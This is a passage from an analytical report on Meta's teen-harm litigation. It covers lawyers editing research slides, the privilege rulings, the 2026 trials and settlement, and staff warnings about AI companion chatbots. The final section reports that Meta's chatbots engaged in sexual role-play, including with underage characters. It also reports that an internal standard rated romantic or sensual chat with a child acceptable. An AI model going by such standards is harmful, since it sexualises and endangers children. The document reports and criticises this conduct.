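O'Connor also describes documents in which staff discussed collaborating with the National Academy of Sciences so that Meta would "get credit" for supporting research and could "greatly shape" the questions. Staff also preferred to ask parents whether Meta shared their interests rather than how well it solved problems on its platforms. She treats both as attempts to bias science. The choice of questions for parents looks more like ordinary opinion polling, but trying to influence what an independent scientific body asks about youth mental health is more serious.

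Documents in the same batch of filings show that Meta set an internal goal of getting academics to "disavow" the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. Meta had briefed Haidt on Instagram's anti-bullying work in 2020.

It is clearer what lawyers changed in the slide deck. In August 2026 a jury in Oakland saw a chat of 7 July 2023 whose date and wording match Document 4. MLex (2026) reported that at least six lawyers began editing the deck while the team was preparing it for Mosseri and Instagram's head of product, Max Eulenstein. They removed figures showing that teenagers saw content about bullying, hate, nudity, and suicide and self-harm at about 1.5 times the adult rate, and eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. They also changed a statement that teenagers and parents were "worried" about social media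 to say that they "care deeply" about it.

Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, wrote in the chat that the edits "could change the outcome of the discussions". A colleague guessed that the lawyers didn't want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify. She backed this up with an in-house lawyer's instruction that the deck should be "buttoned up so there's no litigation exposure risk" for executives at Eulenstein's level or above.

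Fogu testified that "worried" and "care deeply" meant the same thing. He said that when lawyers cut something from the start of the deck, the team made sure to include it later. He also said the meeting went well and led to Teen Accounts in 2024. Mosseri said of the chat, "This is all news to me," and denied ever encouraging staff to bring him less information.

If Fogu is right about the order of the slides, Mosseri may have seen the figures anyway, in which case the lawyers did little harm to the decision. The final version of the deck would be better evidence of this than anyone's memory of it. The launch of Teen Accounts is not good evidence that he saw the figures, because executives can approve a safety feature without knowing how large the problem is. The ratios are also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since 2.5 times a very low rate may still be low, but that was a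 reason to add the rates to the slides, not to remove the comparison.

### Two readings of the crime-fraud exception

Privilege normally keeps legal advice out of court so that clients can speak frankly to their lawyers. The crime-fraud exception removes that protection from communications that serve a crime or a fraud. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia ruled that the exception covered all four documents (*Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, 23 October 2025).

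Williams first assumed that the messages were privileged and rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived the privilege. The District had cited an October 2021 interview in which Clegg denied that the company suppressed research it had commissioned. Williams held that this general public denial did not waive the privilege because it revealed no legal advice.

Her reasoning on the exception had three steps:

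- The District needed to show only probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Meta had sought its lawyers' help for a crime or fraud and had misused their advice. Earlier courts had extended the exception to other misconduct that undermines the legal process.
- The federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health began in October 2022, about a month before the earliest message. The lawyers therefore gave their advice while Meta was already being sued over the subject of the research.
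- According to the messages, whose accuracy Meta did not challenge, lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" research in order to reduce Meta's liability. A reasonable person could believe that the aim was to obscure the facts in those lawsuits.

Williams added in a footnote that she had found only probable cause. She was not asked to decide whether Meta had acted on legal advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct. Meta called the messages routine discussions between lawyers and clients and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

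In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider. She wrote that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (quoted in Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*).

A week later Peter Kang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the federal lawsuits, reached the opposite conclusion on the same documents. Berman quotes much of his reasoning in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*. Kang agreed that advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it irreversibly, could lose attorney-client privilege, but he found that nothing had disappeared. Meta had already produced seven versions of the MYST study, and it told him that it had also kept the original slides and the versions from before the lawyers' advice. He ordered Meta to hand these over so that the plaintiffs could see every change. If the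 earlier versions turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could ask him again.

Kang also noted that he and Williams were applying different law. Some courts require more than probable cause. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) cites a decision by the federal appeals court covering California, under which the party seeking the documents must show that the exception more likely than not applies. Kang considered sworn statements from the employees that Meta's lawyers had never told them to delete, conceal or alter research data, while Williams declined to consider such statements.

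Kang has the better argument about evidence. A company can't hide a sentence from a court by editing a draft if it keeps the earlier draft and hands it over. Williams's standard was also very broad, because much ordinary legal advice makes a company's liability harder to prove.

But Kang's test protects the plaintiffs, and Instagram's executives were the ones who most needed the slides in July 2023, when they had to decide how to protect teenagers that summer. An original deck in an archive lets a jury see the missing figures three years later, which is too late to inform those decisions. Privilege law was not designed to deal with that harm, so Meta could win under Kang's test even if its lawyers had kept important findings from its own leaders.

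Meta asked the District's highest court to intervene before the case ended. The court refused in July 2026 because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to that relief, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*. Williams's orders stayed in force, but because the standard is demanding, the refusal did not endorse her reasoning.

In the federal case, state attorneys general meanwhile again challenged Meta's privilege claims over the slide deck. Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reported that in May, Kang ordered Meta to produce the original version of the deck but again kept the messages about it confidential.

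### The case for legal review

The fullest defence of Meta's lawyers is a brief supporting Meta's appeal, filed by the Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, and NetChoice, a trade association that includes Meta. They argue that lawyers at every large company read drafts for language that an opponent might exploit. An employee may present a guess as the company's conclusion, or write "this is negligence" without knowing the term's legal meaning. The groups say that a lawyer who corrects such a sentence makes the document more accurate, and that the correction should stay confidential.

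They also warn that companies that can't rely on privilege may stop asking lawyers for help and write less down. A Los Angeles state court accepted part of this argument in January 2026, in a ruling that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice quote. It held that legal advice on the direction of future research, on how to describe findings and on whether to publish them is privileged, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Opponents may still use the research itself.

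Facebook's experience in 2021 gives this defence some support, since a careful reviewer would have had the "one in three" slide labelled to show which girls it covered. In August 2026 a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal because the leak had shown how outsiders could misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

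However, the examples in the brief are about loose wording, but the figures on the slides were measurements. A lawyer worried that readers might misunderstand a ratio can ask for a caveat. Removing the ratio from a presentation for the head of Instagram does not make the presentation more accurate. The analyst's argument was about publication, so it doesn't justify keeping findings from Meta's own executives either.

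### Jason Sattizahn and the virtual-reality research

Jason Sattizahn, who studied Meta's virtual-reality products, was among the current and former employees who gave documents to Congress in 2025. He testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. *Meta Faces Whistleblower Claims Over VR Child Safety Research*, a news digest from Improve the News, summarizes critics' claims that Meta ordered researchers to delete evidence of adults sexually propositioning children, reframed studies to obscure risks, and stopped collecting data that showed children under 10 in its virtual spaces.

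The most specific allegation is about an interview in Germany. Sattizahn and a colleague told The Washington Post that a teenage boy said adults in virtual reality had propositioned his brother, who was under 10. They said their boss then ordered them to delete the recording and all written records of the boy's remarks. The final report mentioned that German families feared such approaches but left out the boy's account.

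Meta denied suppressing research. It said the whistleblowers had stitched a few examples together into a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The number of approved studies doesn't refute the allegation, because a company can approve many studies and still control what researchers put in them. The privacy argument is stronger. It might explain why Meta would delete a recording that contained details about a young child, but not why the report left the incident out, since a researcher could have described it without identifying the family. If Sattizahn is right that staff destroyed the recording and the notes, this was worse than the editing of the slides, because nobody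 can recover the original by comparing drafts.

The states suing Meta in Oakland wanted Sattizahn to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta asked the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude his communications with lawyers as privileged. In August 2026 she refused to issue a blanket exclusion, Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reported. "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk," she said. She considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice.

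She said she would rule on each communication separately, and she agreed with Meta that one exhibit was entirely legal opinion. Even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report was privileged, a researcher could still describe what the report had contained before the change. She also doubted whether his evidence belonged in the case, because he had studied virtual reality and the states were suing over Facebook and Instagram. A Los Angeles judge had restricted his testimony in an earlier trial, under different state rules.

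Days later, Gonzalez Rogers applied the same distinction to the chat about the slide deck. Overruling Kang, she held that Meta had redacted business advice rather than legal advice, and the states received the full text during that day's proceedings. Williams and Kang had both treated the messages as privileged but disagreed about whether the crime-fraud exception applied. Gonzalez Rogers did not have to decide that question, because the states did not need to show probable cause of crime or fraud if the advice was not legal advice.

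Her distinction also answers much of the business groups' brief, because companies can still get confidential advice on what the law requires. But a lawyer who helps decide which findings reach the head of a product is doing a manager's job, and a court can examine that decision as it would any other manager's.

### The review of Meta's privilege claims

The dispute then spread from a few chats to a large part of Meta's records. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that in September 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers told Gonzalez Rogers about Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", lawyers' shorthand for withheld documents. They called the hats typical of a "culture of privilege abuse", though the hats were presumably a joke and prove little. Gonzalez Rogers ordered Meta to review 300 documents again.

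In October, Meta agreed to a much larger review under Suzanne Segal, a retired magistrate judge. The review must cover an average of at least 20,000 documents a week and finish by 30 December. *Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions* (Lozano, 2026) reports that, according to a motion the plaintiffs filed on 13 November, Meta had reversed its decision on about 93% of the documents examined so far. Tens of thousands of records came out more than 18 months after the original deadlines.

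The percentage comes from the plaintiffs, but it is harder to dismiss because Meta itself made the reversals. Meta may have dropped some defensible claims to meet the schedule, however. The figure also covers all kinds of withheld records, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers changed research.

The plaintiffs want Judge Gonzalez Rogers to tell jurors about the withheld records and make Meta pay their legal costs. Meta says that its lawyers acted in good faith and that the plaintiffs are using a routine dispute to gain an advantage at trial. The judge will hear the motion on 14 December, before a school district's claims go to trial in February 2027.

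O'Connor suspects that staff wrote so openly about redesigning studies because they had copied in lawyers and believed nobody else would read the messages. The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, which argued for the other side, made a similar assumption when they warned that companies would censor themselves without a reliable privilege. If they are right, Meta's employees will write less about future studies that worry its lawyers.

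## The trials and settlement of 2026

Five cases against Meta went to trial in 2026. Three ended in verdicts, and the other two in a settlement before the jury could decide. Jurors heard about records Meta had handed over while lawyers were still arguing over others it had withheld.

| Case | What the court had to decide | Result | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K.G.M. against Meta and Google, Los Angeles | Whether the companies were negligent | Over $6 million (March) | Meta said it was weighing its legal options |
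| New Mexico, child safety | Whether Meta misled young people about risks, and whether its platforms were a public nuisance | $375 million from a jury (March), then $567 million and required changes from a judge (August) | Judgment entered on 6 August |
| Tennessee | Whether Meta broke the state's consumer protection law | No verdict | Settled on 26 August |
| Four states, Oakland | Whether Meta deceived the public about harm and illegally collected children's data | No verdict | Settled on 26 August |
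| New Mexico, Facebook's public statements | Whether 29 statements misled the public | 26 willfully deceptive (September), $25 billion (October) | Appeal expected |

### The Los Angeles verdict

The Los Angeles case was about one person, known in court as K.G.M. In March the jury found Meta and Google liable. It awarded $3 million in compensation, and punitive damages brought the total above $6 million, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*.

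The verdict rested on negligence, ABA Journal reported. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and jurors can find it whether or not a company knew about the danger. The punitive damages, about half of the award, are the part most relevant to leadership's conduct. California law allows them only for malice, oppression or fraud, and a company owes them only if an officer, director or senior manager took part in the conduct or approved it.

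The jurors had heard about at least one of the chief executive's own decisions when Zuckerberg testified about lifting the ban on cosmetic-surgery filters. But jurors don't usually explain which evidence persuaded them, so the award can't be read as a finding about the filters.

Meta said it respectfully disagreed with the verdict and was evaluating its options. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the companies had strong grounds for appeal and that the March verdicts "might be reduced or wiped away entirely". The sum was trivial for Meta, but the thousands of similar lawsuits still pending were a worry.

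### New Mexico's child-safety case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023, and the court split the trial in two. From February to March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta's statements and omissions about its platforms broke the state's Unfair Practices Act. In May, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard three weeks of evidence, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that a court can order the responsible party to reduce.

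The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) set out how the jury got to its figure. Jurors had to decide how many people under 18 in the state had used the platform because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would not have used it if they had known. They settled on 75,000 and chose the highest penalty the law allows:

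75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

An expert who used Meta's internal data put the average number of New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 on Instagram each month at 180,116. The jury's number, about 42% of that, is an estimate of how many young people would have chosen differently with better information. Some of them may not have been harmed.

Some of the internal evidence was about adults who approach children for sex. In June 2019, Meta staff tested what Instagram recommended to these adults and reported that "26% of the people we recommend to Groomers were Teens". They also found that Instagram recommended similar accounts to users who followed minors' accounts. In an October 2020 chat, an employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

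The 26% would be more informative alongside the figure for ordinary adults, since Instagram has many teenage users and recommends some of them to everyone. The 80% has the same limitation as Monica Lee's finding about extremist groups, because some of those adults would have found the children anyway. Still, a company doesn't need a baseline to conclude that it should stop recommending teenagers to people it has identified as groomers. The 2019 test came more than a year before August 2020, when Meta declined to make teenagers' accounts private by default.

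Biedscheid also cited research on how Meta kept teenagers on its apps. A presentation from May 2020 described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens". One of its graphics showed "Fewer Notifications" leading to "Fewer Sessions" and then to "Less Time Spent". In August 2022 staff reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used it at hours when most people would be losing sleep.

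The 18.3% doesn't show a rise from the 3.1% and 12.5% in Meta's earlier surveys of problematic use. Those surveys measured how users of all ages felt, while the 2022 figure measures what teenagers did.

These documents are good evidence of what Meta's employees knew. Whether executives also knew depends on who read the documents, but a court can hold a company responsible for what its staff knew without deciding that question. It is therefore easier to prove that Meta knew than that Zuckerberg did, and New Mexico had to prove only the claim about the company.

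Biedscheid found that New Mexico had a youth mental health crisis and that problematic social media use was one of its causes. The evidence of a crisis is solid. Suicide deaths among the state's adolescents were 31% higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013, and major depressive episodes among its young people more than doubled in about a decade.

His evidence of causation was weaker. He cited two US Surgeon General advisories and the testimony of a psychiatrist, Anna Lembke, who described "an explosion" of people seeking help for addiction to digital media. The 2023 advisory said only that features such as autoplay and endless scrolling had the potential to encourage excessive use. The passage he quoted from the 2026 advisory reported a correlation between frequent social media use and worse heart health among students.

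Meta pointed to other explanations for teenagers' declining mental health. One of its exhibits, a National Academies report, listed gun violence, climate change, parental attitudes, poverty and isolation among the proposed causes. Biedscheid accepted that many things shape mental health and noted that New Mexico's children face more of them than most. His finding that social media was *a* cause doesn't establish how much of the crisis Meta caused, and it is compatible with both these other explanations and the small average effects that Allcott and colleagues found in adults.

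Another expert estimated that 70,784 children in the state experienced sexual abuse involving technology in 2023. The estimate covers technology in general, not just Meta's apps.

In August Biedscheid left the jury's $375 million verdict in place and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for the state's young people, Hendrix reported. He also required Meta to change its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. Torrez called the ruling a "blueprint" for other states, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*.

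### Tennessee and Oakland

Another trial was already under way in Nashville, where Tennessee's lawyer Tom Cartmell had told jurors in July that Instagram's notification sounds trigger dopamine responses in developing brains, and that Meta knew this and saw it as a way to gain users. Meta replied that Instagram had no features that set it apart from many other popular sites, according to CVN, a company that films trials. If true, this helps Meta more against a charge that Instagram is unusually harmful than against the charge that Meta misled people about it.

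A Meta executive, Miki Rothschild, testified that teenagers' safety and privacy were the company's top priorities, and said it had added staff, collected less data from teenagers and given up business. Swift (2026) reported in *Meta executive, Tennessee expert offer different views of teen protection priorities* that the state's lawyers answered with an internal chat suggesting that Meta weighed protections for teenagers against their publicity value and return on investment. The chat makes "top priorities" hard to take literally, though most companies ask what a feature will return, and weighing a protection this way is not the same as refusing it.

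Tennessee's case against Meta ended in a settlement before the jury reached a verdict. CVN's *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026) lists the case as settled on 26 August. The state's share was $751.9 million, according to the law firm Baker Donelson.

The Oakland trial began on 18 August and lasted just over a week. It covered California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, four of the 29 states that had sued together in federal court in 2023. They accused Meta of designing features to hook children, hiding the harm, and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely if not impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

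Jurors heard Béjar's opinion of the company's priorities and saw the chat about lawyers editing a slide deck. Mosseri had begun defending Instagram's record on safety and privacy when the two sides settled. Zuckerberg was on the witness list but had not yet testified, so the jury never heard the states' lawyers question him in person about what he had known.

The settlement was a consent judgment, which a court enters as its own order and can enforce. A judge who approves one does not decide whether the accusations were true. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), the two sides described the test for approval as whether the deal is "fair, reasonable and equitable and does not violate the law or public policy". Meta maintained in the same motion that its actions had been reasonable and lawful at all times.

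Virginia's attorney general said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" for years, an allegation on which no jury ruled in this case. Haley Hinkle of the campaign group Fairplay told Tech Policy Press that by asking the court to approve the changes, Meta had admitted that law enforcers can regulate the design of its platforms. That claim goes too far, because a company can agree to an order that it believes a court could not have imposed. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, made the more modest point that both sides to a settlement give something up.

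Judge Gonzalez Rogers received the document at 6 a.m. on 26 August and entered the judgment later that day. She worried about ways around the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise them. But she said she would not prolong such complicated litigation "for a tweak", Daily Journal reported.

### The money

Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The company put the total at $18 billion, apparently counting a large award to Texas. The states receive about $5.3 billion of the $17 billion only if YouTube and TikTok, which were not parties to the case, adopt similar protections and pay the same amount between them. The remaining $12 billion or so is guaranteed.

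California, for example, is guaranteed about $153.6 million a year, or $1.54 billion over the decade, and could receive up to $2.2 billion, according to the trade site PPC Land. The other 30% of the maximum is conditional. The first instalment was due by 26 September 2026, and later ones are due each January. Each state receives money only after a court has entered that state's consent judgment.

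When the states report the payments to the tax authorities, they must also classify at least half of the money as restitution and remediation. Federal law generally stops companies from deducting what they pay a government over a violation of law, but makes an exception for those two categories. Meta may therefore recover some of the cost through lower taxes.

Even the full $17 billion comes to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The required changes may cost Meta more than that if teenagers use its apps much less as a result.

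### Old proposals, now required

Several of these changes were ones that Meta's own staff had proposed and its executives had refused or weakened.

| Proposal | What Meta did at the time | Term for users under 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban cosmetic-surgery filters | Lifted a temporary ban in 2020 | Banned |
| Hide like counts | Offered as an option in 2021 | Hidden, though accounts differ on whether teenagers can reverse this |
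| Turn on break reminders by default | Offered as an option in 2021 | On by default, after every 15 minutes |
| Make it easier to report bad experiences | Gave Béjar no commitment | Better reporting tool, with a response to 90% of reports within six hours |

The filter ban is narrower than the one Margaret Gould Stewart proposed in 2019, which would have covered adults too. Letting adults keep using the filters addresses much of Zuckerberg's objection that a ban would be paternalistic. Meta could have adopted the same compromise in 2020.

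The term on like counts is harder to assess because sources describe it differently. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes a ban on showing the number of likes or reactions to anyone under 18, while Baker Donelson and Platformer describe a default setting that hides the counts. When Meta earlier hid them by default, most users restored them. If teenagers can do the same now, many may see the counts again, though even a default would protect far more of them than the 2021 option did.

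Béjar had also proposed a 90% standard, but his depended on whether teenagers said the tools helped them. The settlement's 90% standard measures how quickly Meta responds, so Meta could answer nearly every report within six hours by telling the teenager that the comment broke no rule, which is the response that had frustrated Béjar.

Other terms go well beyond what the well-being researchers had asked for. Users under 18 are limited to two hours a day and blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Teen Accounts had only reminded them to leave after an hour. Meta must also hold back notifications overnight and during school hours, and offer teenagers a feed that chooses posts without using their personal data.

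If other platforms agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This condition benefits Meta commercially, since the company would otherwise lose teenagers' time to TikTok. There is also a public-health argument for it, because adults who left Instagram in the 2020 deactivation experiment moved to other apps, and teenagers may do the same if only one company's apps are limited. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the conditional payments would ever come due. The two sides told her that some states were suing the rivals or considering laws that could force similar changes on them.

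Meta must also maintain, review and improve its existing protections against harmful content. This requirement matters because Meta's safety staff warned in 2025 that the company was neglecting the software that detects self-harm and eating-disorder posts.

Meta's acceptance of these terms doesn't prove that its staff had been right years earlier, because a company facing enormous penalties will agree to things it considers unnecessary. The California Attorney General says Meta will make the changes within months, so engineering difficulty was not the main cause of the long delays.

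### The auditor and outside research

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, half as long as the payments last, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The California Attorney General says the auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources", must report regularly and can raise concerns with the states. The auditor will work with a bipartisan committee of six attorneys general to decide whether Meta is complying. Swift (2026) noted in a comment for MLex that New Mexico's child-safety order has no such provision, and former employees who had spoken out against Meta regarded the auditor as a key element of the settlement.

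The auditor may matter most for another part of the settlement, which forbids Meta to make false, misleading or deceptive statements about its safety features. For instance, when Meta boasted about how many teenagers kept the "Take a Break" reminder on, outsiders could not find out how few had set it, a number an auditor could ask for.

However, parents are unlikely to see the auditor's data, according to Jeff Allen, a co-founder of the nonprofit Integrity Institute. He told Tech Policy Press that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. If he is right, six attorneys general will be much better informed, but parents and academics will still depend largely on leaks, lawsuits and what Meta chooses to publish.

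A new research foundation may help with this. Meta will give it data from users who consent, and outside researchers will use the data to study teenagers' well-being. This is close to what Haugen and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski called for in 2021. But teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't. For example, teenagers who are hiding an eating disorder from their parents are among those the research most needs to include, but they seem less likely to volunteer.

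The California Attorney General's list of the settlement's main terms does not mention AI chatbots, although Biedscheid had found earlier that month that harmful engagement included people's sexualized exchanges with Meta's chatbots. The settlement also does not affect the lawsuits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

### New Mexico's $25 billion case

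New Mexico did not join the settlement. In September it went back to court with a different lawsuit, filed in 2021, over what Facebook had told the public about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. Much of the lawsuit concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested the personal data of millions of Facebook users and was involved in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

The jury considered 29 statements by the company and its executives and found 26 of them willfully deceptive. Nine of the 26 were about how Facebook responded to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Of the five trials, this one produced the most direct finding about leadership's honesty, because the jury ruled on each statement separately and found the deception deliberate.

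Judge Francis Mathew then set the penalty. According to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), he noted that the 26 statements spanned more than 11 years and that many came from Zuckerberg and Sandberg. He found that Facebook continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. For instance, after the scandal it promised to tell users when an app had misused their data. It did so for two apps out of thousands, while apps tied to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. Mathew also quoted a private email about introducing new privacy options, in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should be able to adjust their settings but added, "obviously don't encourage it."

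This is strong evidence that executives told the public things their staff had contradicted. It doesn't show that they rejected research on teenagers or refused changes to feed ranking, which were not the subject of the trial.

Meta spokesman Alex Burgos said the company disagreed with the verdict and had a constitutional right to manage its platforms as it thought best. That right is a good defence of Facebook's decisions about which posts to remove, but the state complained that Facebook had described those decisions falsely.

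The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how the jury counted. For each of 11 statements that appeared in major news outlets, it counted 2.1 million violations, roughly the state's whole population. For each of 15 statements that Facebook made through its own channels, it used an estimate of the state's Facebook users:

11 × 2,100,000 + 15 × 1,386,648 = 43,899,720

At $5,000 per violation, the maximum is about $219.5 billion. Mathew considered that amount justified under state law but reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

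Under this method, a New Mexican who used Facebook is counted 26 times and a baby 11 times. The penalty comes to nearly $12,000 per resident. Meta argued that the state had not shown that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered because of them.

The jury in the child-safety case had a stricter instruction, to count a young person only if better information would have made a difference. The $25 billion penalty is 67 times that jury's $375 million, although the penalty per violation was about a ninth as high. The totals don't measure how badly Meta's leaders behaved in the two cases, or how often they ignored their researchers.

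Several legal experts expect the count of violations to be a weak point on appeal. In *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said the most vulnerable point was whether a violation counts without proof that a particular person saw or relied on the statement. He added that if Meta lost in the state courts, it could still ask the US Supreme Court to find the penalty excessive. Goldman asked, "How many times can a single person be duped by the same entity?" Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law was less sure that the penalty would be reduced, because state law allows a penalty for each willful violation.

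Other states had already given up similar claims for much less. As part of the August deal, 46 states and two territories settled their Cambridge Analytica claims for $459 million, an average of under $10 million each. Florida's attorney general had accused the others of settling for peanuts. Daphne Keller, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, told Hendrix that New Mexico's verdict suggested he might be right. An appeals court could still change that comparison a great deal.

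Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said in October that the company was confident it would win on appeal. Torrez thought an appeal could take three or four years. The debt grows by 15% a year in the meantime, so if Meta lost after four years it would owe about $15 billion in interest on top of the penalty. Mathew postponed deciding whether to appoint the independent monitor the state wants.

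## Staff warnings about AI chatbots and minors, 2023–2026

New Mexico's child-safety lawsuit also produced the most direct evidence of how Meta's leaders react to warnings about an AI product. Within weeks of the state's filing in December 2023, Meta's child-safety staff were objecting to a new product that could hold sexual conversations with users.

Meta's AI companions, which it also calls AI characters, are chatbots with a personality that people talk to for company. They are separate from Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant. Meta released them in early 2024. That July it opened AI Studio, a tool for creating custom chatbots, to the wider public, according to Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a summary of an Axios story. The nonprofit Common Sense Media found that more than 70% of teenagers had used AI companions like these and half used them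 regularly, Fortune (2025) reported.

### Objections to romantic companions

The staff's messages became public on 26 January 2026, a week before the New Mexico trial. The Reuters story *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, republished by LexisNexis, quotes several of them.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected that a product creating romantic AI companions under the age of 18 for adults was not "advisable or defensible". Davis, the head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors".

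Clegg worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"? He also predicted an "inevitable societal backlash", which did come. He had raised similar concerns about Meta's reputation in the dispute over cosmetic-surgery filters.

In the quoted messages, staff cited no surveys or experiments, which distinguishes this dispute from those over private accounts and like counts. They were predicting how people would use something new, though objecting to an adult's romance with a simulated child doesn't require an experiment.

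### What Zuckerberg reportedly decided

The state alleged that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", had rejected the recommendations of its integrity staff. But the filing cites no documents written by Zuckerberg and relies on other people's accounts of his views.

| Document | Source of the account | What it reports about Zuckerberg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message, February 2024 | An employee whose name is redacted | He wanted to block "explicit" conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults using under-18 companions for romance |
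| Meeting summary, 20 February 2024 | Writer not named | He wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex |
| Messages, March 2024 | Two employees | He had rejected parental controls |

Zuckerberg reportedly agreed with Sinha and Davis that adults should not have romances with underage characters. He also wanted some protection for teenagers, although the phrase "at least younger teens" does not make clear what he wanted for 16- and 17-year-olds. The summary says he wanted to present the policy as a matter of choice and "non-censorship". That is a reasonable position on what adults discuss with a chatbot, and the passages Reuters quoted mention only adults as an example. The headline's claim that he "blocked curbs" for minors therefore rests mainly on the parental controls.

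The refusal of parental controls is the clearest case in these documents of leaders overriding staff, whoever made the decision. The evidence that Zuckerberg made it is weak. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", and that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The employee was repeating what those leaders had said about Zuckerberg, and a manager who wants to end an argument may use the chief executive's name without much basis. Anna Stepanov's 2020 note about feed ranking was better evidence, because she had briefed Zuckerberg herself.

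Stone, Meta's spokesman, accused the state of cherry-picking. He said that even the documents the state chose "clearly show Mark Zuckerberg giving the direction" to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage chatbots for romance. This is a fair correction to the state's account, but Stone was also relying on second-hand notes. Meta can't treat such notes as proof of Zuckerberg's orders only when they help him. In the replies Reuters quoted, Stone did not deny that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls.

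Low expected use is a poor reason for Meta's refusal to build the parental controls. Few Instagram users turned on optional features such as hidden like counts, and parents might have been no more active, so the controls might not have protected many teenagers. But a switch that few parents used would also have reduced engagement very little. The principle of choice doesn't explain the refusal either, because a parental switch would have given families more choice.

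Meta also failed to enforce the limits that Zuckerberg reportedly wanted. In April 2025, more than a year after those discussions, The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots included overtly sexualised underage characters and engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages. Users may have created some of the characters, since anyone could make one by then, but Meta ran the service and had known about this danger since January 2024.

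According to the March 2024 messages, staff were also working on "Romance AI chatbots" that under-18s would be allowed to use. Meta was apparently starting to allow romance for teenagers while barring at least the younger ones from explicit sex. A similar distinction later appeared in its written rules.

### The content risk standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that defined acceptable and unacceptable replies from the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to the Reuters article published by Global News.

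A whole section dealt with users who describe themselves as children, as eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed 'Romantic or Sensual' Chats With Children* explains. These are some of the document's rulings:

| Reply | Ruling |
| --- | --- |
| Romantic or sensual conversation with a child | Acceptable |
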